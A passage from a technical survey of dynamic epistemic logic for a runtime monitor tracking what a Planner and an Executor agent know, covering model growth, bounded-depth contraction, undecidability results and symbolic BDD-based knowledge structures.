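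Models often grow more slowly than the upper bound. The exact number of worlds after an update is the sum of the numbers of events possible in each current world. The event model for the notice has three events, so the bound for ten updates of the two-world model is 2 × 3^10 = 118,098 worlds. But only two of the three events are possible in any one world, so the model reached 2,048 worlds before contraction.

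Growth is redundant when the new worlds are bisimilar to others, and contraction removes it. But if every new world satisfies some formula that the others do not, the growth reflects real differences in what the agents know, and contraction cannot undo it.

### Ten notices about ten services

Suppose the company can freeze each of ten services separately, and let p_i mean that service i is frozen, for i from 1 to 10. The Planner knows which services are frozen and the Executor does not. The starting model has 2^10 = 1,024 worlds, one for each combination of freezes. The Executor then gets one chance to read a notice about each service, and the Planner never sees whether it does. Each chance doubles the number of worlds, so the final model has 2^10 × 2^10 = 4^10 = 1,048,576 worlds.

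Contraction removes none of these worlds. Any two differ in whether some service k is frozen or in whether the Executor has read the notice about some service k. If they differ in whether k is frozen, p_k is true in one and false in the other. If they differ in whether the Executor has read the notice, the formula K_E p_k ∨ K_E ¬p_k ("the Executor knows whether service k is frozen") is true only in the world where it has. The monitor cannot drop any world as unreachable either, because the Planner considers it possible that the Executor has read nothing, an Executor that has read nothing considers every combination of freezes possible, and for each combination the Planner considers every reading history possible.

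A model of the Executor's knowledge alone would never need more than 1,024 worlds. With one agent whose relation satisfies S5, the same worlds are accessible from every reachable world, so any two reachable worlds that agree on the facts are bisimilar. This no longer holds with several agents. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) note in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that the number of combinations of facts is finite, but the same combination can appear in many worlds that differ in what agents believe. In the example, each combination appears 1,024 times because the Planner does not know what the Executor has read.

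The designer can avoid the million worlds here because the ten freezes are independent. Ten separate models with four worlds each contain the same information, and the monitor can test a requirement about one service in that service's model. This stops working when the services are linked, for example if the company never freezes two services at once, or if a notice reveals only that at least one of two services is frozen.

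### A message and its acknowledgements

In the second case, the model grows slowly but without limit. When a freeze occurs, the Planner sends the Executor a message. The Executor acknowledges it, the Planner acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. The channel can lose any message, and an agent that does not receive the expected message stops sending.

Let v be the world without a freeze, and let w_k be the world with a freeze in which exactly k messages have arrived. After n messages, the possible worlds are v and w_0 to w_n, which makes n + 2. They form a chain, where the letter on each link shows which agent cannot tell the two worlds apart:

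v –E– w_0 –P– w_1 –E– w_2 –P– w_3 – …

The Executor cannot tell v from w_0 because it receives nothing in either. The Planner cannot tell w_0 from w_1 because it does not know whether its first message arrived. After that, the sender of the latest message is the agent that cannot tell the next two consecutive worlds apart. The model gains only one world per update because message k can arrive only if all earlier messages have arrived. In every other world, nothing can arrive.

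To show that no two worlds in the chain are bisimilar, define a series of formulas:

φ_0 = p, φ_1 = K_E p, φ_2 = K_P K_E p, φ_3 = K_E K_P K_E p, and so on.

Each φ_k is true exactly in the worlds where at least k messages have arrived. This holds for φ_0, since p is false only at v. Suppose it holds for φ_k. Then φ_k is false in the world just before w_k in the chain. The agent whose operator comes next in the series cannot tell that world from w_k, so φ_{k+1} is false at w_k. It is also false in all earlier worlds, because φ_k is false there. From w_{k+1} onwards, that agent's links lead only to worlds where φ_k is true, so φ_{k+1} is true there. Therefore, φ_k is true at w_k and false at w_j whenever j < k, and p distinguishes v from all the other worlds. Bolander and Burigana use a similar argument for a chain that ends in a dead end, telling its worlds apart by their distance from the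 end.

| Updates | Same notice each time, contracted | Ten different notices | Message and acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 32,768 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 12 |

Limiting the depth of formulas would let the monitor merge worlds at the far end of the chain. It would not help with the ten notices, because formulas of depth one already distinguish all the worlds there.

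### Why the messages never produce common knowledge

If all n messages arrive, the actual world is w_n, which is n + 1 steps from v. "Everyone knows that everyone knows … p" is therefore true with n repetitions of "everyone knows" and false with n + 1, so each message that arrives adds one level. But C_G p is false in every world of the chain, because a path of links leads from each one to v, where there is no freeze. Further messages lengthen the chain at the other end but don't remove the link between v and w_0, since the Executor receives nothing in either world.

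Halpern and Moses prove that no other protocol does better. They start from the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together but have no plan to attack until they agree on one. Their messenger needs an hour for each trip and may be captured. Even though the messenger completes every trip that night, the generals still cannot attack.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. With none delivered, the second general does not know of the plan. Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, but that some protocol leads to an attack after k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. So k delivered messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

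Their theorem about common knowledge covers any fact and any group of at least two agents. It assumes that messages may stop arriving at any point, and that an agent that receives nothing cannot rule out that the others are receiving nothing either. Under these conditions, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge then had no messages arrived.

The proof again removes the last delivered message. At least one member of the group did not receive it and has the same history with or without it. When a fact is common knowledge, every member knows that it is common knowledge, so any one member's history determines whether the group has common knowledge. Removing the message therefore doesn't change whether the group has it, and repeating the step removes all the messages.

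The theorem still allows common knowledge that does not depend on messages. Halpern and Moses give the example of agents with a shared clock. At five o'clock, it becomes common knowledge among them that it is five o'clock. A freeze listed in a calendar that every agent receives at start-up can also become common knowledge without messages. If the agents can learn of a freeze only over a lossy channel, a monitor for C_G p will return "false" after every message while its model keeps growing. The designer should then require a fixed number of levels or one of the weaker forms of common knowledge.

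### Which updates add worlds

Whether an update can add worlds depends on how many of its events are possible in the same world.

| Type of update | Example | Events possible in one world | Effect on the number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | The company tells all agents together that there is a freeze | at most one | stays the same or falls |
| Public event that changes facts | The company lifts the freeze in front of all agents | at most one | stays the same or falls |
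| Reading that everyone expects | The Executor is certain to read whether there is a freeze | one | stays the same |
| Semi-private announcement | The Executor learns either that there is a freeze or that a patch is waiting, and the Planner does not learn which | up to two | can double |
| Hidden event | The company tells only the Planner that it has lifted the freeze | up to two | can double |
| Unreliable event | The Executor may have read a notice, or a message may have got lost | up to two | can double |

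In *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019) call an update non-expanding if it never adds worlds. Public events are non-expanding. So are event models in which any two events that an agent might confuse, directly or through a chain of other events, have contradictory preconditions. The expected reading is non-expanding because "read yes" requires p and "read no" requires ¬p. A semi-private announcement adds worlds only if its two formulas can both be true, as they are when there is a freeze and a patch is waiting.

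In Maubert and colleagues' example of a hidden event, one agent learns that p has just become false while the other notices nothing. The new model therefore contains both the old situation and the new one.

Under Thielscher and Son's definition of adding a belief, the model also grows when only one agent gains the belief. The new model keeps all the old worlds to represent what the other agents believe, adds a copy of them for the agent with the new belief, and adds a new actual world. A model with N worlds becomes one with 2N + 1, so ten such additions turn a model with two worlds into one with 3,071 before contraction.

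The surest way to bound growth is to use only non-expanding events, such as public announcements. A public announcement never adds worlds, and if it changes the model, it deletes at least one. A system with private channels can't use only such events, but occasional public announcements still help. In the acknowledgement chain, a public announcement of p deletes v. All remaining worlds then agree on p and lead only to worlds where p is true, so they merge into one. With the ten notices, publicly announcing the status of every service leaves 1,024 worlds, which also merge into one. The company cannot use this method for facts that some agents must not learn.

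Limiting preconditions and postconditions to plain facts, without knowledge operators, does not keep the model small. The events for the ten notices already meet this restriction. The acknowledgement chain can meet it too, if the designer adds a fact that records whether the exchange is ongoing.

### Why a monitor cannot check every future

Some verdicts depend on what can still happen. Suppose the Executor must eventually learn p. To return "false", the monitor must establish that no possible sequence of future events would make K_E p true. The corresponding question in epistemic planning, called the plan existence problem, is whether some sequence of available events leads from a given model to one where a goal formula is true. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

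According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), the plan existence problem is undecidable even with two agents, no common knowledge and no events that change facts. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proves that it remains undecidable if preconditions also contain no nested knowledge operators. Earlier proofs needed either nested operators in preconditions or events that change facts. Achilleos's proof covers any system of two or more agents, including those whose relations satisfy S5. The problem is decidable for a single agent that has negative introspection.

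Achilleos uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Given pairs of strings, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, produces the same text from joining the first strings as from joining the second strings. For example, the pairs (0, 01) and (10, 0), in that order, give 010 both times.

Achilleos translates each puzzle into a planning problem in which two chains of worlds store the two texts. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds the strings of one pair to the ends of the chains. In the second, each action removes the last symbol from both chains, which works only if the symbols match. The plan succeeds if it removes both texts completely, so an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would also solve the puzzle.

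The proof needs models of unlimited size because nobody can say in advance how long a matching text must be. *To Be Announced* (2020) likewise attributes the undecidability to the unlimited repetition of actions rather than to the initial model or the goal. If events never add worlds and there are finitely many facts, only finitely many models can arise, and an algorithm can search them all. The table gives the complexity of three such questions, as reported by Maubert and colleagues. EXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

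| Question | Public announcements | Public events that change facts | Conditions on facts only | Any events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can some sequence of events reach the goal? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Can a controller that sees everything reach the goal whatever its environment does? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Can a group of agents reach the goal when each acts only on its own knowledge? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

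In the column "conditions on facts only", preconditions and postconditions contain no knowledge operators, so the events possible next depend only on the current facts. A finite graph whose nodes record the latest event and the current facts can therefore generate every possible history, even though the possible-world model grows without limit. Maubert and colleagues give an algorithm for the controller's question that takes (k + 1)-fold exponential time for a goal of modal depth k. The group's question is undecidable even for two cooperating agents, but becomes decidable in some cases where the agents can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows.

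The monitor can still test K_E p now, because the current model is finite and the labelling procedure takes polynomial time in its size. Undecidability affects only verdicts about the future. The monitor can try longer and longer sequences of events until it finds one that leads to K_E p, but if none exists, the search may never end. A monitor for unrestricted event models must therefore sometimes return "undecided" even though the requirement can no longer be met. Bollig's monitors avoid this problem because they start from a finite automaton that describes all executions in advance.

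### What makes belief updates expensive

Van de Pol and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether a formula is true after a given sequence of updates to a given model, a problem closer to the monitor's task. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete and ask which features of the input make it hard. They consider seven features: the number of agents, facts, updates, and events per update; the size of the preconditions; and the size and modal depth of the formula.

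The positive result requires limits on both the number of updates u and the number of events per update e. Computing the models one after another then takes time e^u multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. Limiting only one of the two is not enough, under standard assumptions of complexity theory. Several other combinations of limits also fail, including limiting the number of agents, events per update, precondition size, formula size and modal depth all at once.

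The proof for that last combination builds a model that grows without redundancy. It starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of truth values makes a propositional formula with m variables true. The first m updates create a world for every possible assignment. Further updates check the parts of the formula one by one and record in an extra fact whether all of them are true. The formula is satisfiable exactly if the extra fact is true in some final world. Contraction cannot avoid listing the assignments, because the worlds that represent them differ in their facts.

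All of the hardness results hold with limited modal depth, so deeply nested formulas alone do not explain the difficulty. The journal version, *Parameterized complexity of theory of mind reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic*, similarly concludes that higher-order beliefs such as "you believe that I believe" are not the source of intractability in human reasoning. *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, by Bolander and Lequen, later classified all the combinations, and the journal published a correction to that paper in 2025.

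Each update usually has few possible events, but the number of updates grows for as long as the system runs. With two events each, ten updates multiply the bound by 1,024 and forty multiply it by about a trillion. A monitor that reaches its memory limit should return "undecided" for the requirements it can no longer test. It should not simply delete worlds, because removing one that the Executor cannot rule out may make K_E ¬p appear true. If the company later publicly announces the current value of every fact in the model, the monitor can start again from a single world.

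## Limiting how deeply agents reason about each other

A monitor for K_P K_E p needs only a model that is correct for every formula of modal depth up to 2, meaning those whose knowledge operators are nested at most two deep. It can discard distinctions that affect only deeper formulas, such as K_E K_P K_E p (the Executor knows that the Planner knows that the Executor knows p). This stops the acknowledgement chain from growing and also shrinks models that full contraction does not. However, the smaller model can be wrong about deeper formulas, and events whose conditions mention knowledge can reduce the depth to which it is reliable.

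### Agreement up to a fixed depth

Full bisimulation requires two worlds to match however far one follows the agents' relations. The bounded version, b-bisimulation, requires this for only b steps. Burigana (2025), in *Epistemic Planning*, a conference tutorial, defines it recursively:

- Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if they agree on every fact.
- Two worlds w and w′ are (b + 1)-bisimilar if they agree on every fact and, for each agent i, every world that i cannot rule out at w is b-bisimilar to some world that i cannot rule out at w′, and vice versa.

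In finite models, two worlds are b-bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of depth b or less. "Everyone knows" adds one level of depth. Common knowledge has no finite depth, so the result does not cover it.

After five delivered messages, the acknowledgement chain has seven worlds, and w_5 is the actual one:

v –E– w_0 –P– w_1 –E– w_2 –P– w_3 –E– w_4 –P– w_5

The only world without a freeze is v, which is five steps from w_4 and six from w_5. Every formula up to depth 4 therefore has the same truth value at w_4 and w_5. The depth-5 formula K_E K_P K_E K_P K_E p is true at w_5 and false at w_4.

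Partition refinement can compute these classes if it stops early. After h rounds, its blocks are the classes of h-bisimilar worlds.

### Why merging is not enough

One way to shrink the model is to merge all b-bisimilar worlds, just as full contraction merges all bisimilar worlds. Bolander and Burigana call the result the standard contraction and show that it can be much larger than necessary.

Their counterexample is a chain with a single agent. The version in Burigana's tutorial has b + 1 worlds, w_b to w_0, and p is true in all of them. Each world leads only to the next, w_0 leads nowhere, and w_b is the actual world. For every h below b, a formula of depth h + 1 expresses that h steps lead to a dead end, and it is true only at w_h. No two worlds are therefore b-bisimilar, so the standard contraction keeps them all. But the truth of a formula of depth b at w_b can depend on whether p is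 true at w_0, not on whether w_0 leads anywhere. A single world where p is true, with a link to itself, therefore satisfies the same formulas up to depth b as w_b.

Merging fails here because its requirements for distant worlds are stricter than necessary. After d steps, a formula of depth b has only b − d levels left to evaluate, so a world d steps away needs to be correct only up to depth b − d.

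### The rooted contraction

Bolander and Burigana's rooted contraction uses this weaker demand. It works in four steps:

1. Find the depth of each world, which is the length of the shortest path to it from the actual world. The world's bound is b minus its depth. Delete all worlds with a negative bound.
2. Find out which worlds can stand in for others. World x represents world y if the bound of x is at least that of y and the two agree on all formulas up to y's bound.
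3. Delete every world that a world with a larger bound represents. If several of the remaining worlds represent each other, keep one of them.
4. Redirect the links. If a kept world x has a positive bound and leads to y, link x to a kept world that agrees with y up to one level less than x's bound. Worlds with bound 0 get no outgoing links.

In the single-agent chain, w_b represents every other world, so only w_b remains, and its link to w_{b−1} becomes a link to itself. Bolander and Burigana prove that the rooted contraction is b-bisimilar to the original and that no b-bisimilar model has fewer worlds. If step 4 uses a fixed order of the worlds to choose between equally good targets, no such model has fewer links either.

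They also prove that the rooted contraction can be exponentially smaller than the standard one. Their example is a binary tree of height b in which each level has its own fact. Each leaf also has links to a different set of worlds on the leftmost branch. Two worlds on level n satisfy the same formulas up to depth b − n, because formulas of that depth are too shallow to reach the extra links. Some formula one level deeper is true in one world and false in the other. The standard contraction therefore keeps all 2^(b+1) − 1 worlds, but the rooted contraction needs only one per level. For b = 20, it has 21 worlds instead of about two million.

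The example of ten notices about ten services gives a similar saving. Formulas of depth 1 distinguish all 1,048,576 worlds, so merging removes none. But if the monitor tests only formulas up to depth 2 at the actual world, the rooted contraction has 2,047 worlds. These are the actual world, 1,023 worlds for the other reading histories the Planner considers possible, and one world for each of the 1,023 other combinations of freezes.

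One drawback of a rooted contraction is that its structure can depend on how the program has named the worlds, because the order of the names determines which links survive. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, by Bolander and colleagues, removes this dependence with a canonical contraction. This describes each world by a signature, which lists the facts true there and, for each agent, the signatures of the accessible worlds to one level less depth. It then chooses between possible targets by a fixed order on signatures instead of names. Any two b-bisimilar models therefore have identical canonical contractions, so a monitor can recognise an earlier state with a hash table, as it can with full contraction.

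### The depth budget

After an update, the truth of a shallow formula can depend on whether a deeper one was true before. Suppose a status light that neither agent can see comes on exactly if the Executor knows p. The event that sets the light has the postcondition K_E p, which has depth 1. Afterwards, "the Planner knows that the light is on" is true exactly if K_P K_E p, which has depth 2, was true before. A monitor whose model was reliable only to depth 1 might have been wrong about K_P K_E p, so it can now be wrong about whether the Planner knows that the light is on, even though that formula has depth 1.

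Bolander and Lequen proved a general limit on this loss. Suppose two models are b-bisimilar and the same event occurs in both, with preconditions and postconditions of depth at most d, where d is no greater than b. The updated models are then (b − d)-bisimilar. A world h steps from the actual one is right only to depth b − h, so the monitor can rely on its evaluation of a condition of depth d there only if h is at most b − d. The updated model is therefore reliable for b − d steps.

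The monitor can calculate in advance how deep its starting model must be. To test a requirement of depth 2 after five updates whose conditions have depth 1, it has to start with a model that is accurate to depth 2 + 5 × 1 = 7, because each update lowers the guaranteed depth by 1. Five questions from the Executor about the freeze would lower it from 7 to 2 if each has the precondition ¬K_E p.

The actual loss may be smaller than the theorem allows. Nothing is lost as long as every contraction so far has left a fully bisimilar model. A monitor can therefore use full contraction at first and begin to use up its budget only after the first contraction that discards something.

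The number of levels that messages use depends heavily on how the designer writes the preconditions. In the acknowledgement chain, message k can arrive only in w_{k−1}. If p is the only fact, the precondition for message k needs depth k − 1 to pick out that world, so five messages use 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 levels. If the designer adds a fact that records whether the exchange is still going on, the preconditions contain no knowledge operators and the messages use no levels.

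### How large a bounded model can get

If all conditions are plain facts, d is 0 and the guarantee stays at b after any number of updates. The monitor can therefore contract the model to the same depth after every event. With finitely many facts and agents, there are only finitely many signatures to a given depth, so the contracted model has a bounded size.

The limit can still be enormous. Bolander and colleagues count the possible signatures for f facts and a agents. There are N_0 = 2^f signatures of depth 0, and the number for each further level is

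N_h = 2^(f + a × N_{h−1}).

This formula allows any relations between worlds. If the relations represent knowledge and satisfy S5, far fewer signatures can occur, because each agent considers the actual world possible and is certain of what it knows itself. For one fact and two agents, the numbers are:

| Depth | Signatures, any relations | Signatures, S5 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 |
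| 2 | 2^65, or about 3.7 × 10^19 | 128 |
| 3 | 2^(2^66 + 1) | 2^31, or about 2.1 billion |

The last column follows from counting what one agent can know. The Executor's knowledge to depth 2 is a set of pairs, each combining a value of p with what the Planner knows to depth 1. There are four such pairs, and the set must contain the actual pair, which leaves 2^3 = 8 possibilities. The Planner also has 8 possibilities, and p can be true or false, so there are 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 signatures.

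In a rooted contraction, two worlds with the same bound h have different signatures of depth h, and only the actual world has bound b. With one fact, two agents and S5 relations, a contraction to depth 3 therefore has at most 1 + 128 + 8 + 2 = 139 worlds. Adding a second fact raises the 128 to 2^64. A real system may stay far below these upper limits, but they do not guarantee that the model will fit in memory.

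For small cases, canonical contractions allow a monitor to work entirely from a table. Each canonical contraction to depth 2 corresponds to one signature of the actual world, so with one fact and S5 relations there are at most 128 models. If all conditions are plain facts, the designer can compute in advance which model each event leads to from any other. The monitor is then a finite automaton with at most 128 states that evaluates every formula up to depth 2, including K_P K_E p.

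### A false report of common knowledge

After five delivered messages, p is not common knowledge, because a path leads from w_5 to v. Suppose the monitor now contracts the seven-world chain to depth 3.

| World | Steps from w_5 | Bound | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_5 | 0 | 3 | stays as the actual world |
| w_4 | 1 | 2 | w_5 represents it, since p is true everywhere within two steps of either |
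| w_3 | 2 | 1 | w_5 represents it, since p is true everywhere within one step of either |
| w_2 | 3 | 0 | w_5 represents it, since p is true at both |
| w_1, w_0, v | 4, 5, 6 | −1, −2, −3 | deleted |

The Planner's link from w_5 to w_4 becomes a link from w_5 to itself. In the one world that remains, p is true and both agents' relations lead only back to that world. Every formula up to depth 3 has the right truth value there. But p is true in all reachable worlds, so the labelling procedure reports that C_G p is true. A monitor that accepted this would let the two agents begin a joint action that requires common knowledge.

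The contraction yields the same single world for b = 4 and b = 5. It first keeps v at b = 6, where it also keeps all the other worlds. For any fixed b, p wrongly appears to be common knowledge once b messages have arrived. Adding the extra fact about the exchange does not prevent this error, because the contraction to depth 3 then keeps w_5, w_4 and w_3, and p is true in all three.

The contraction is guaranteed to preserve the truth values of formulas only up to depth 3, so the monitor must not evaluate C_G directly on a model that may have lost information. It can instead test "everyone knows p", "everyone knows that everyone knows p" and so on, up to the guaranteed depth. If any of these is false, C_G p is false. If all are true, the monitor should return "undecided".

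The standard contraction is safer for this purpose. At depth 3 it keeps five worlds of the chain, because it merges only w_3, w_4 and w_5, and a path still leads to v. Merging preserves every link, so any path to a world where p is false survives in the smaller model. Merging can also create new paths, which may hide common knowledge, but it never makes a plain fact falsely appear to be common knowledge. This remains true after further updates if their conditions are plain facts. A designer who needs verdicts on C_G p may therefore prefer the standard contraction, even though its model is larger.

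### Results from planning

Bolander and colleagues developed the method for epistemic planning. Their search starts with the depth bound b equal to the depth of the goal. It contracts each model to the current bound and abandons a branch when that bound falls below the depth of the goal. If it finds no plan, it starts again with a larger b.

The method is provably sound, so every plan it returns works in the full model. It is also complete in the sense that, if a plan with u events exists, the search finds a plan when the bound b reaches c × u + o, where the conditions have depth at most c and the goal has depth o. If no plan exists, the bound can keep rising forever, as expected for an undecidable problem. For a fixed b, the version that recognises earlier states runs in (b + 1)-fold exponential time. The exponential part depends only on the numbers of facts and agents, so planning becomes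 tractable if both are small and fixed.

The experiments in the 2024 preprint compared the simpler version of the new algorithm, which does not recognise earlier states, with breadth-first search using full bisimulation contraction. Breadth-first search tries all shorter plans before longer ones. The new algorithm was consistently faster on standard problems, including Coin in the Box, Selective Communication and Collaboration through Communication. In most cases the two programs computed about the same number of states, which suggests that the speedup came from smaller models.

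The largest reported difference was on Switches, a problem designed to show the algorithm's strength. One agent has to turn on several switches, each supervised by a different agent, and everyone else believes nothing has happened.

| Switches | Depth-bounded search | Full contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | no result after 30 minutes |

The goal involves only facts, so the bounded search could work at b = 0, where every model shrinks to a single world. At that bound it also ignored all communication actions, because their preconditions involve knowledge. The times therefore do not separate the gain from smaller models from the gain from having fewer actions to try. Adding the ninth switch still multiplied the running time by about eleven, even with one world per model, so the search itself had become the bottleneck.

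The version published in 2025 uses a new planner called DAEDALUS. Bolander and colleagues report that it performed better on several benchmarks than EFP 2.0, an earlier planner that contracts states fully.

Guiding the search is another way to try to speed up planning. Briglia and colleagues use a graph neural network, which takes a possible-world model as a graph and estimates how many events separate it from the goal. The planner then explores promising models first. On new problems from domains in the training data, the guided search typically explored 64 states, compared with 242 for breadth-first search. However, both took about one second, and the guided search solved 59 of 66 problems while breadth-first search solved 61. With a network trained on two domains and tested more widely, the guided search also explored fewer states than breadth-first search, but typically took 4.1 seconds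 instead of 1.4. Briglia and colleagues attribute the slow running times mainly to their program's lack of batch processing.

The learned estimates do not make the models smaller. Both searches used full contraction, and the model at the end of a given plan has the same size whichever search finds it. Such a network would not help a monitor that tests K_E p in the current model, because that test involves no search. It could help only if the monitor looked for a future sequence of events that makes K_E p true.

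In *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Feng and Lakemeyer (2026) also limit how deeply agents reason about each other, but without contracting models. They translate a question about a later state into one about the initial state and keep the depth limit throughout the translation, which makes the planning problem decidable.

### What carries over to a monitor

A monitor performs the same updates as a planner, so the contractions and the budget rule apply to monitoring unchanged. Restarting with a larger b is harder for a monitor. A planner still has the initial model and can begin again, but a monitor can restart only if it has kept that model and a complete log of events. It then has to replay the log while the system continues to run.

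Restarting is not a permanent solution either. A planner needs enough depth for one plan of limited length, whereas a monitor may run for months. If every update has a condition of depth 1, testing a requirement of depth 2 after a thousand updates requires an initial depth of 1,002. The designer should therefore write conditions as plain facts wherever possible. Otherwise, the monitor has to subtract the depth of each update's condition from the remaining depth and return "undecided" once the result is less than the requirement's depth. A public announcement of the current value of every fact restores the initial depth.

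Planning algorithms can also recover from discarding a branch too early, since a later round with a larger bound will reach it again. A monitor's verdict may release or block an action immediately, so the monitor needs to check the depth before every evaluation.

The rooted contraction measures all distances from a single actual world. If a monitor cannot determine whether the Executor has read a notice, it has several candidates for that world. It can contract a separate copy of the model for each candidate and give a definite verdict only if all copies give the same result, but this multiplies the memory it needs.

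The worlds at the boundary of a rooted contraction have no outgoing links, so the monitor's check for agents with no possible worlds would raise false alarms there. The check should cover only worlds with a positive bound.

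## Storing worlds as formulas instead of a list

The monitor must list a model's worlds before contraction can shrink the model, and for the ten notices about ten services the list has 1,048,576 entries. With a symbolic representation, the monitor instead stores a formula that is true in exactly the possible worlds, and it works out what the agents know by manipulating that formula.

### Knowledge structures

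Van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues (2016), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, define a knowledge structure by three parts:

- a vocabulary V, which is a finite set of true-or-false variables;
- a state law θ, which is a formula over V without knowledge operators. Each assignment of truth values that satisfies θ is a possible world, or "state";
- a set O_i of observed variables for each agent i. Agent i cannot tell two states apart if they agree on every variable in O_i.

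The three-world model of the Planner and the Executor needs two variables: p means "there is a freeze", and y means "the Executor has read that there is a freeze". The law is y → p, because the company sends notices only during a freeze. The Planner observes p and the Executor observes y. Three of the four assignments satisfy the law, one for each world.

To evaluate K_i φ, the monitor checks φ for all values of the variables that agent i does not observe:

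K_i φ is equivalent to ∀(V \ O_i)(θ → φ).

Here ∀x φ means "φ with x set to true, and φ with x set to false". The Executor does not observe p, so:

K_E p = ∀p((y → p) → p) = ((y → true) → true) ∧ ((y → false) → false) = y

The Executor therefore knows p in exactly the states where it has read the notice. The monitor evaluates nested knowledge starting with the innermost operator. K_P K_E p becomes ∀y((y → p) → y), which is false in every state because the Planner cannot rule out that y is false. For common knowledge, the monitor repeats the same calculation until the result stops changing. For C_G p, the rounds give p, then p ∧ y, then false.

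The designer can also add the monitor to the structure as an agent with its own observed variables. The same calculation then gives the monitor's verdicts.

Van Benthem and colleagues prove that every finite model with S5 relations has an equivalent knowledge structure, and vice versa. If two worlds agree on all the facts, the structure needs extra variables to tell them apart.

Each of the ten services gets three variables. For service k, these are p_k ("service k is frozen"), y_k ("the Executor has read that it is") and z_k ("the Executor has read that it is not"). The law consists of twenty conditions, y_k → p_k and z_k → ¬p_k for each k, which together represent all 1,048,576 worlds.

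### Binary decision diagrams

A short law helps only if the monitor can compute with it efficiently, so symbolic checkers store the law as a binary decision diagram (BDD). Each inner node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for "true" and one for "false". Following the edges from the top leads to a final node, which gives the value of the formula. Every path tests the variables in the same order. To keep the diagram small, the checker merges identical subgraphs and leaves out any node whose two edges lead to the same place.

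The BDD of the law for the ten services has 32 nodes, with three inner nodes per service and two final nodes. Unlike ten separate models, a knowledge structure can also represent links between the services. For example, adding a rule to the law that the company never freezes two services at once increases the BDD to 49 nodes.

Gattinger (2018) explains in *New Directions in Model Checking Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that each formula has exactly one BDD for a given variable order. A monitor can therefore check immediately whether two formulas are equivalent by comparing their BDDs. If an update leaves no possible worlds, the law's BDD is the single node "false". Combining two BDDs with "and" or "or" gives a diagram no larger than the product of their sizes. Building a BDD from a formula is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

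A BDD's size can depend heavily on the variable order. For ten services, the formula "some service is frozen and has a patch waiting" takes 22 nodes if the order puts each service's freeze next to its patch. If all ten freezes come before any patch, it takes 2^11 = 2,048 nodes, because the BDD has to distinguish every combination of frozen services. Designers should therefore keep related variables together.

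### Relations that observed variables cannot express

Observed variables always give relations that satisfy S5, so they cannot represent false beliefs. They also cannot represent every kind of knowledge. In an example from Gattinger, Alice observes whether p ∧ q is true but does not observe p or q separately, so no subset of {p, q} describes what she observes. The designer can fix this by adding a variable that is true exactly when p ∧ q is true and letting Alice observe it.

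The more general solution is a belief structure. It replaces each set O_i with a formula Ω_i over two copies of the vocabulary. Unprimed variables describe the current state and primed ones a state that the agent may consider possible. Ω_i is true for exactly the pairs of states that agent i's relation links. For Alice, Ω is (p ∧ q) ↔ (p′ ∧ q′). For an Executor that believes in a freeze whatever the facts, Ω_E is simply p′. The monitor then evaluates belief by checking all values of the primed variables:

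B_i φ is equivalent to ∀V′(θ′ → (Ω_i → φ′)).

### Updating a formula

A public announcement of ψ strengthens the law θ and changes nothing else. The monitor replaces any knowledge operators in ψ using the rule above, then changes θ to θ ∧ ψ. With three muddy children, where pᵢ means that child i is muddy, the father's statement changes the law to p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ p₃. Under this law, K₁ p₁ is equivalent to ¬(p₂ ∨ p₃), so the first child knows she is muddy exactly when she sees two clean faces. When all three say they don't know, the law becomes "at least two children are muddy".

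When the Executor learns from a semi-private announcement whether ψ is true, the monitor adds one new variable x to the vocabulary and to O_E, and adds x ↔ ψ to the law. The number of states stays the same.

General events need a transformer, the symbolic counterpart of an event model (Gattinger 2019, *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*). It adds variables that identify the event, a law that specifies the preconditions, and a formula for each agent that specifies which events the agent confuses. If the event changes facts, the transformer also gives each changed fact p a new value and stores the old value in a copy, p°, because the agents' earlier knowledge was about the old value.

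The freeze that the company lifts at noon, without the Executor suspecting anything, shows how this works. The structure starts with the vocabulary {p} and the law p. The transformer adds q for "the company lifts the freeze" and sets the new value of p to p ∧ ¬q. The Executor's formula for the event is ¬q′, since it considers only "nothing happens" possible. After the update, the vocabulary is {p, q, p°} and the law is

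p° ∧ (p ↔ (p° ∧ ¬q)).

The vocabulary has grown from one variable to three. Gattinger proves that the monitor can remove an added variable if the law fixes its value. Here p° is always true, so the law simplifies to p ↔ ¬q. In the actual state, q is true and p is false. B_E p is still true there, because the Executor considers possible only the states where q is false, and p is true in those.

An event model with m events needs about log₂ m new variables, rounded up. The vocabulary therefore grows by a few variables per update, while the list of worlds might double. Ten notices about the same freeze, with three possible events each, bring the vocabulary from one variable to 21. The law's BDD has 23 nodes, which is small compared with 2,048 worlds but larger than the contracted model's four. After a thousand such notices, the contracted model still has four worlds, while the structure has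 2,001 variables.

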